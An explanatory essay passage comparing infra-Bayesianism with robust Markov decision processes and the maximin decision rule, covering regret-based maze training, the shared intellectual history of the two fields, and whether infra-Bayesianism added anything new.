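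Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a maximin adversary, which looked for mazes with the lowest reward. The resulting agents failed even when the cheese was in the corner. For most training distributions, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80 percent of the adversary's mazes, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary generator's mazes with the cheese in the corner. As with the meteor, a hopeless case in an unweighted set can make every policy's worst case equally bad. An infra-Bayesian agent would need to separate the unsolvable mazes from the others in its prior, whereas regret discounts them automatically.

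Regret is hard to estimate because it depends on the best possible reward in each environment, which is usually unknown. A common estimate of that reward is the highest the agent has achieved there so far. In a harder task with keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the unusual mazes, so this estimate could miss large regrets. With this estimate, the more advanced regret method did worse than domain randomisation. It did well when Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best reward exactly, which they could do because the mazes were small.

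*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls errors in estimating regret a fundamental challenge for this kind of training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one attempt to reduce these errors. The theorem also covers only mazes that the adversary can produce. When the original distribution had no mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could move the cheese.

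Minimax regret isn't always less cautious than maximin. In the trap bandit, there would be only about a 6 percent chance that it would choose to pull the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe. Otherwise, it would avoid that arm. In a safe world, its expected regret over 100 rounds would be about 37.5, compared with 40 for always avoiding the arm.

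## Did the two fields develop independently, and what would that prove?

The two fields developed only partly independently. Both took the maximin rule from older work in statistics, game theory and economics, but they had little visible contact for several years after 2020.

One could argue from the overlap that the rule must be sound, because separate groups with different aims arrived at it. One could also argue that infra-Bayesianism was redundant, because everything useful in it already existed. Nobody seems to have published either argument in this form. Both conclusions could be true, since a sound idea may gain little from a second formalism.

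### Ancestors in common

Abraham Wald recommended the rule to statisticians in the 1940s for problems in which they had no prior. He took the idea of a game against nature from John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley extended that theory to games with many steps and solved them by repeated substitution, as robust value iteration does. Scarf's stock problem followed in 1958 and Ellsberg's urns in 1961.

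Gilboa and Schmeidler justified maximin in 1989 by proving that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions must act as if it applied maximin to some closed convex set of distributions. One condition is that if the agent finds two bets equally good, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Another is that mixing any two bets with the same sure payment, in the same proportion, never changes which one the agent prefers. Bayesian choice requires this for mixtures with any third bet, not just a sure payment. Peter Walley's 1991 book started from prices instead, and treated a lower expectation as the most that someone would pay for an uncertain payoff.

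Engineers developed robust control from about 1980, designing controllers that keep a system stable under every model close enough to the nominal one. Around 2000, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into economics and connected them with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

Research on robust Markov decision processes drew on several of these traditions. Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. Iyengar's 2005 paper took rectangularity from Epstein and Schneider, who had extended Gilboa and Schmeidler's model to decisions over time, so the robust Bellman equation comes partly from the economics of ambiguity. El Ghaoui, who co-wrote the other 2005 paper, came from robust optimization.

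### How infra-Bayesianism reached the same rule

Kosoy has said she began thinking in this direction in 2016. Her 2017 paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* already used closed convex sets of distributions as hypotheses, but only for predicting sequences. It generalised logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The 2020 infra-Bayesianism sequence, which took five months to prepare, extended the idea to agents that act.

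Diffractor and Vanessa wrote in the opening post on infra-Bayesianism that the theory "builds on 'imprecise probability'", the field of Walley's book. They had also searched for results about nonrealizability. The best they found for an agent that only observes was a theorem by Cosma Shalizi, which requires the true process to be ergodic (roughly, to settle into a stable long-run pattern). They reported few results for reinforcement learning, and the post names no work on robust Markov decision processes. One possible reason is that researchers in robust planning described their problem as error in estimated probabilities, so a search for nonrealizability could easily have missed their work.

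Imprecise probability also influenced Kosoy less than the post suggests. She told AXRP in 2021 that she had not read much about it when she had the idea, and had probably only heard of it in outline. She described the main novelty as connecting it to the theory of reinforcement learning. In 2022 she again told AXRP that mostly decision theorists and economists had used imprecise probability. The claim of novelty is reasonable for learning under nonrealizability, but Iyengar had made much the same connection for planning in 2005.

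The emphasis in the acknowledgements had reversed by 2025, when Appel and Kosoy called robust Markov decision processes "the basis for our own" approach and mentioned imprecise probability in a footnote. That phrase describes the paper's own framework, so it isn't evidence that robust planning inspired infra-Bayesianism in 2020. The table shows what the main infra-Bayesian texts acknowledge.

| Text | Imprecise probability | Robust Markov decision processes |
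|---|---|---|
| Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020 | Named as the foundation | Not named |
| Kosoy on AXRP, 2021 | Named as the foundation, little read at the time | Not named |
| Appel and Kosoy, 2025 | One textbook, in a footnote | Named as the basis, with a survey and several papers on learning |
| Aryal and colleagues, 2026 | Walley and Isaac Levi | Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui |

The last two papers don't cite Wald, Scarf, Ellsberg, or Gilboa and Schmeidler, and the 2025 paper also doesn't cite Walley or either of the 2005 papers on robust planning. These omissions don't show ignorance of the older work, since textbooks and surveys cover it and Kosoy's 2024 paper on imprecise bandits describes Ellsberg's experiment.

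### Contacts and uptake

The clearest early contact between infra-Bayesianism and mainstream learning theory was in game theory. Tian and colleagues studied how an agent can learn while playing against others. They stated their result for zero-sum games, but Kosoy remarked that it can also be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian Markov decision processes, which are games against nature. So the first regret bound for this kind of infra-Bayesian agent came from researchers working on a different problem. In March 2023, someone on the forum that hosts the 2020 sequence offered a \$500 prize for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory.

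In the other direction, no mainstream paper on robust optimization or robust reinforcement learning seems to have built on an infra-Bayesian result so far. Citations could understate the influence, because a learning theorist could use infra-Bayesian theorems without encountering the term. For example, Appel and Kosoy announced their 2025 paper to the alignment community as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but neither its official title nor its abstract contains the word "infra-Bayesian".

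The way infra-Bayesianism was presented may also have slowed its uptake. The 2020 sequence now opens with a notice that its notation is obsolete. One reader called the sequence his favourite work of that year on the foundations of agency, but added that he didn't understand it. The entry on infra-Bayesianism in nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, is only a few sentences long.

The theory has received public money. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme on AI systems with safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024) set out its thesis in *Safeguarded AI* as programme director. The project list of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Kosoy. Appel and Kosoy also thank ARIA among their funders. The list marks the project as closed, but other projects have the same label, so this may mean only that its funding period ended.

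A programme can fund research on a theory without being built on it. An outline of Dalrymple's plan mentioned an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", but a reader who had studied the theory under Kosoy for half a year wrote that neither he nor Kosoy could tell what this meant. Another reader guessed that it meant testing the planned safety system in a video game. More recently, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs about real software and hardware. Such proofs are a different route to guarantees from infra-Bayesianism, which is a theory of agents with incomplete hypotheses.

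### Does the agreement show that the rule is sound?

Four groups arrived at the same worst-case rule: statisticians working without priors, operations researchers studying a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand, engineers with imperfect models, and alignment researchers worried about agents too small to model their whole world. If each group had found the rule independently, this would be some evidence that it suits agents who can't justify a single prior.

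The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a field is to adopt maximin if the rule is sound, and on whether the fields adopted it independently. As a rough example, suppose a field adopts maximin with probability 0.8 if the rule is sound and 0.4 if it isn't. One adoption then doubles the odds that the rule is sound. Three independent adoptions multiply the odds by eight, which raises a 50 percent chance to 89 percent. If the second and third fields took the rule from the first, the odds only double, and the chance rises to 67 percent.

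The history is somewhere between these cases. Kosoy had heard of imprecise probability but hadn't studied it, and Iyengar built directly on the economists.

The argument is weaker still because a field may adopt maximin for convenience, since it leads to problems that can be solved through duality in optimization and a simple recursion in planning. To use invented numbers, if a field would adopt the rule with probability 0.7 even when it was unsound, three independent adoptions would raise the probability that the rule is sound from 50 percent to only 60 percent. The agreement therefore proves little unless the fields would have rejected an unsound rule that was easy to compute with.

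The fields also agree more about representing uncertainty by sets of probabilities than about how to make decisions with them. Some of the people who worked hardest on these sets, including Levi and Walley, didn't make maximin their main rule. Suppose the share of red balls in an urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent can have either \$45 or a ticket that pays \$100 if it draws red. Under maximin, the ticket is worth \$40, so the agent takes the money. Levi's rule allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Both options are acceptable, because the ticket is best if the share is 0.6 and the money is best if it is 0.4. (Levi then lets the agent use the worst case to choose among the acceptable options.) Walley would let the agent reject an option only if another had a higher expected payoff under every distribution, so he would also allow both.

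Something similar happened within AI safety in 2020, when Michael Cohen, who was working on agents that avoid irreversible mistakes, noticed that his algorithm for choosing actions resembled infra-Bayesianism. He and Kosoy concluded in an online exchange that they were using similar objects to prove different things. His results assumed realizability, which infra-Bayesianism is meant to do without, so his use of a worst case does not support her solution for nonrealizability.

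Mainstream researchers who have run into misspecified models themselves provide better support for her choice of problem. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, point out that if a model is wrong, the ambiguity set around it must be large enough to contain the true distribution, which makes decisions too cautious.

For example, it might rain on 10 percent of weekdays and 45 percent of weekend days, while a forecaster's model ignores the day of the week and puts the chance at 20 percent. An interval centred on 20 percent must run from 0 to 45 percent to include both true rates. An ice-cream seller would then plan for a 45 percent chance of rain on a Tuesday. Dellaporta and colleagues respond by building the set with a form of Bayesian inference that is less sensitive to a wrong model. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead hold the hypothesis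 "the chance of rain on a weekday is at most 15 percent", which is true and makes no claim about weekends. Both approaches treat misspecification as a practical problem, but they solve it differently, so the success of one would not show that the other is right.

Agreement on maximin also can't support the parts of infra-Bayesianism that go beyond it. Robust planners with rectangular sets don't need the offsets in the infra-Bayesian update, so their success is no evidence for the offsets. Kosoy has acknowledged that a rule equivalent to the update appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, though without a-measures. But this match is close to a mathematical necessity, because anyone who asks an agent to keep ranking its options as it ranked whole plans beforehand will end up with the same ranking. The match suggests that both pairs of researchers reasoned correctly from dynamic consistency,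 but it doesn't show whether an agent should be dynamically consistent.

Policy dependence also appears in mainstream work, in Xue and Sun's robust version of performative prediction. This parallel supports modeling people's reactions to a policy, but not ruling out false predictions as contradictions, which Xue and Sun's version doesn't need to do.

### Was the formalism redundant?

The case that infra-Bayesianism is redundant starts with the dates. Wald had the rule by the 1940s, Dean, Givan and Leach had a worst-case treatment of merged states by 1997, and Iyengar and others had the planning algorithm by 2005. Group DRO and its successors improved some neural networks without any infra-Bayesian theory. Kosoy concedes part of this, since she names the combination with reinforcement learning theory as the main contribution rather than the update rule.

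But priority alone is too strict a test. It would make Iyengar's work redundant too, because a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty sets have finitely many corners is a special case of the games that Shapley solved in 1953. Iyengar added a way to build the sets from data and a proof that planning with them takes little more computation than ordinary planning. It is fair to judge infra-Bayesianism the same way, by what it achieved that other work had not.

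The alignment work added new mathematics about robust decisions and did not only rename existing results. The best example is its work on learning when nobody supplies the sets. Lim, Xu and Mannor had treated a narrow case in 2013, and Tian and colleagues had covered the case with visible states. Appel and Kosoy gave a general condition for when a class of sets is learnable at all, and a bound that is better than Tian and colleagues' when there are enough episodes.

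It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the formalism. The paper's measure of difficulty generalises one by Foster and colleagues, who were not working on infra-Bayesianism. The algorithm that imitates a prediction market has three acknowledged inspirations. Logical induction and Kosoy's 2017 paper come from alignment research, but Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura had published the third, defensive forecasting, by 2005. A learning theorist who knew Foster's work and defensive forecasting might have found the same algorithm, although nobody had.

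The 2025 paper's framework uses ordinary credal sets. It doesn't need a-measures, because the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode and doesn't have to reconsider it halfway through. Kosoy has written that a good update rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. She added that it isn't clear how general the sets need to be, and that her work on learning pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets. So the strongest result from this research programme supports learning with sets of distributions, but provides little evidence about the more elaborate objects that distinguish infra-Bayesianism.

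Defenders can reply that infra-Bayesianism shouldn't be judged by whether present training methods use it. On AXRP in 2021, Kosoy gave several reasons for the work, none of which was improving the performance of current systems. She wanted to understand what learning means for an agent that can't model its whole world. She also argued that anyone who wants to prove an AI system aligned will eventually have to deal with nonrealizability. Self-improving agents raise this problem, for example, because they have to reason about themselves. If that is the aim, it is unsurprising that today's language models don't use infra-Bayesian methods.

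The reply is fair, but it could excuse any amount of delay, so the theory also needs nearer goals that it could fail to meet. Kosoy named one in the same interview when she said she expected the first paper to prove regret bounds for simple cases such as infra-Bayesian bandits or Markov decision processes. The papers of 2024 and 2025 did so. Guarantees for a capable agent are much further away. The 2025 algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Aryal and colleagues list large hypothesis classes and function approximation (which includes neural networks) as open problems for their agent. A guarantee that no practical system can satisfy would help alignment only by clarifying the problem.

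### What would tell the two readings apart?

Another success for worst-case training wouldn't help us decide between the two readings, because we would expect it under either. A mainstream method that depended on something specific to infra-Bayesianism would be more informative.

The update rule could provide one. In the example of tigers moving from the lowlands to the highlands, managers who update every distribution separately abandon the best plan after the first year. If engineers used offsets to keep a robot or a trading system from making the same mistake, they would be relying on the infra-Bayesian update. The method would have to beat simply storing the original plan and following it, so a convincing case would need a problem too large to plan fully in advance.

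Games with several learning agents could provide another. Two agents can't both contain exact models of each other, which makes the usual Bayesian assumption hard to satisfy. In 2021 Kosoy conjectured that infra-Bayesian agents would learn to play only rationalizable strategies, meaning those that make sense against rational opponents. They would then earn at least the highest payoff they could guarantee against such opponents. The table shows one player's payoffs in a game where the opponent always does better by choosing left.

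| | Opponent chooses left | Opponent chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 |
| Bottom | 4 | 3 |

Plain maximin picks bottom, which guarantees 3. An agent that learned that the opponent never chooses right would pick top and earn 10, but in this small game, any agent that kept a record of the opponent's moves would also learn to pick top. A proof of the conjecture for a broad class of games, with an algorithm that other researchers then used, would be strong evidence against redundancy.

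The open problem of learning unknown sets efficiently is a third test. A fast algorithm built from the deliberately incomplete hypotheses in Appel and Kosoy's proof would show that infra-Bayesian reasoning is useful in practice. If the algorithm came instead from research on games, as the first bound did, the case that infra-Bayesianism is redundant would be stronger.

Neither outcome would show that maximin is the right rule. Kosoy has asked which other decision rules would still let an agent learn natural classes of hypotheses, which bears more directly on this. A proof that few other rules would allow such learning would be a better argument for maximin than the number of fields that use it.
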